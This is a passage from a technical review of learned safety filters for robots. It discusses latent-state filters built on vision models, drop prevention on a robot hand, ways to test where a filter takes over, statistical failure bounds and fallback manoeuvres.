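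*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses general-purpose vision networks to compress each image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and trains a critic on these states with the discounted recursion. The four simulated tasks include a humanoid putting an apple in a bowl and one car following another. Adjusting the vision network while training the filter substantially improved collision avoidance.

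In the apple task, the simulator outputs only whether the robot's hand touches the bowl, so a second network has to learn the margin function ℓ from these labels. Any error this network makes at ℓ = 0 moves the boundary of the safe set before the critic adds its own errors.

The evaluation measures each filter's successes and violations in 50 episodes, its speed and size, and how well the learned ℓ recognises failures. None of these measures locates the boundary of V. One of the tasks, a Dubins car seen from above, has only three underlying state variables, so a grid solution could have provided an exact boundary for comparison.

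Chuang and colleagues tested their learned correction much more extensively on a physical robot hand. The hand handled four objects at six wrist orientations, over 4,800 targets and 13.3 hours of operation. One version of the controller got the object's position from motion capture, and the other used a depth camera on the wrist. They ran each version on the same 1,200 targets with and without the filter.

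With motion capture, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, and the share of targets reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With the camera, drops fell from 88 to 46. The wineglass accounted for 40 of those 46, and drops of the other three objects fell from 37 to 6.

These results are good evidence that the filter prevents drops in this task with these controllers. They don't show whether it acts as late as it safely could, or how it would perform with a controller that pushes the object towards the edge of the hand's reach. Nobody has a reference boundary for a hand with 16 joints and a moving object. The racing-car trials described earlier have the same limitation, since they counted collisions.

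### Testing where the filter takes over

Without a reference solution, an engineer can still measure part of the boundary error. The engineer can use bisection, as in *Contract2Reach*, to find states where the learned V is zero, then simulate the safety controller from each state and from points progressively further inside the safe set until it succeeds. The distance from the learned boundary to the first success includes the controller's own errors, so it may exceed the error in V, but it is the distance that matters when the filter takes over. The largest distances are worth reporting alongside the average.

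Ties need separate tests because random boundary states seldom land on them. One can find them by simulating several fixed manoeuvres, such as full left and full right, from each boundary state and keeping the states where two different manoeuvres do almost equally well. The test for creases by Jimenez and colleagues can be used to find more candidates. In the most demanding run, the task controller then steers the system straight towards a tie, as in the Dubins car example.

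Thresholds should be based on tests of the complete system in operation. The formula from the sampling check works for any distribution of states, including those at which the filter takes over. If the filter takes over 1,000 times in independent runs and the system stays safe each time, the failure rate is at most 0.69% per takeover, with 99.9% confidence. For a robot whose filter takes over 20 times a day, that limit still allows about one failure a week.

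Such a result holds only for the task controller used in the test, as the quadrotor's two task controllers show. An engineer who replaces the task controller has to repeat the test, so designing the filter and the task separately loses some of its appeal. A low misclassification rate does not replace this test, as ConDR's collisions in the six-variable aircraft game showed.

Finally, the filter needs a fallback for when the learned gradient is close to zero or the optimiser finds no acceptable action. It could simulate a few complete manoeuvres, choose the one whose smallest margin is largest, and stick with it even if another scores the same. The filter can also use these simulations as a second monitor and intervene while at least one manoeuvre still succeeds, even if the learned V is well above its threshold.

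A fixed fallback can prevent a system from completing its task. In a simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, a quadcopter whose fallback was to stop and hover stayed safe but got stuck behind an obstacle. The fallback also has to succeed from the states where the filter will use it, so it needs its own test from those states, under the strongest disturbance the engineer can find.
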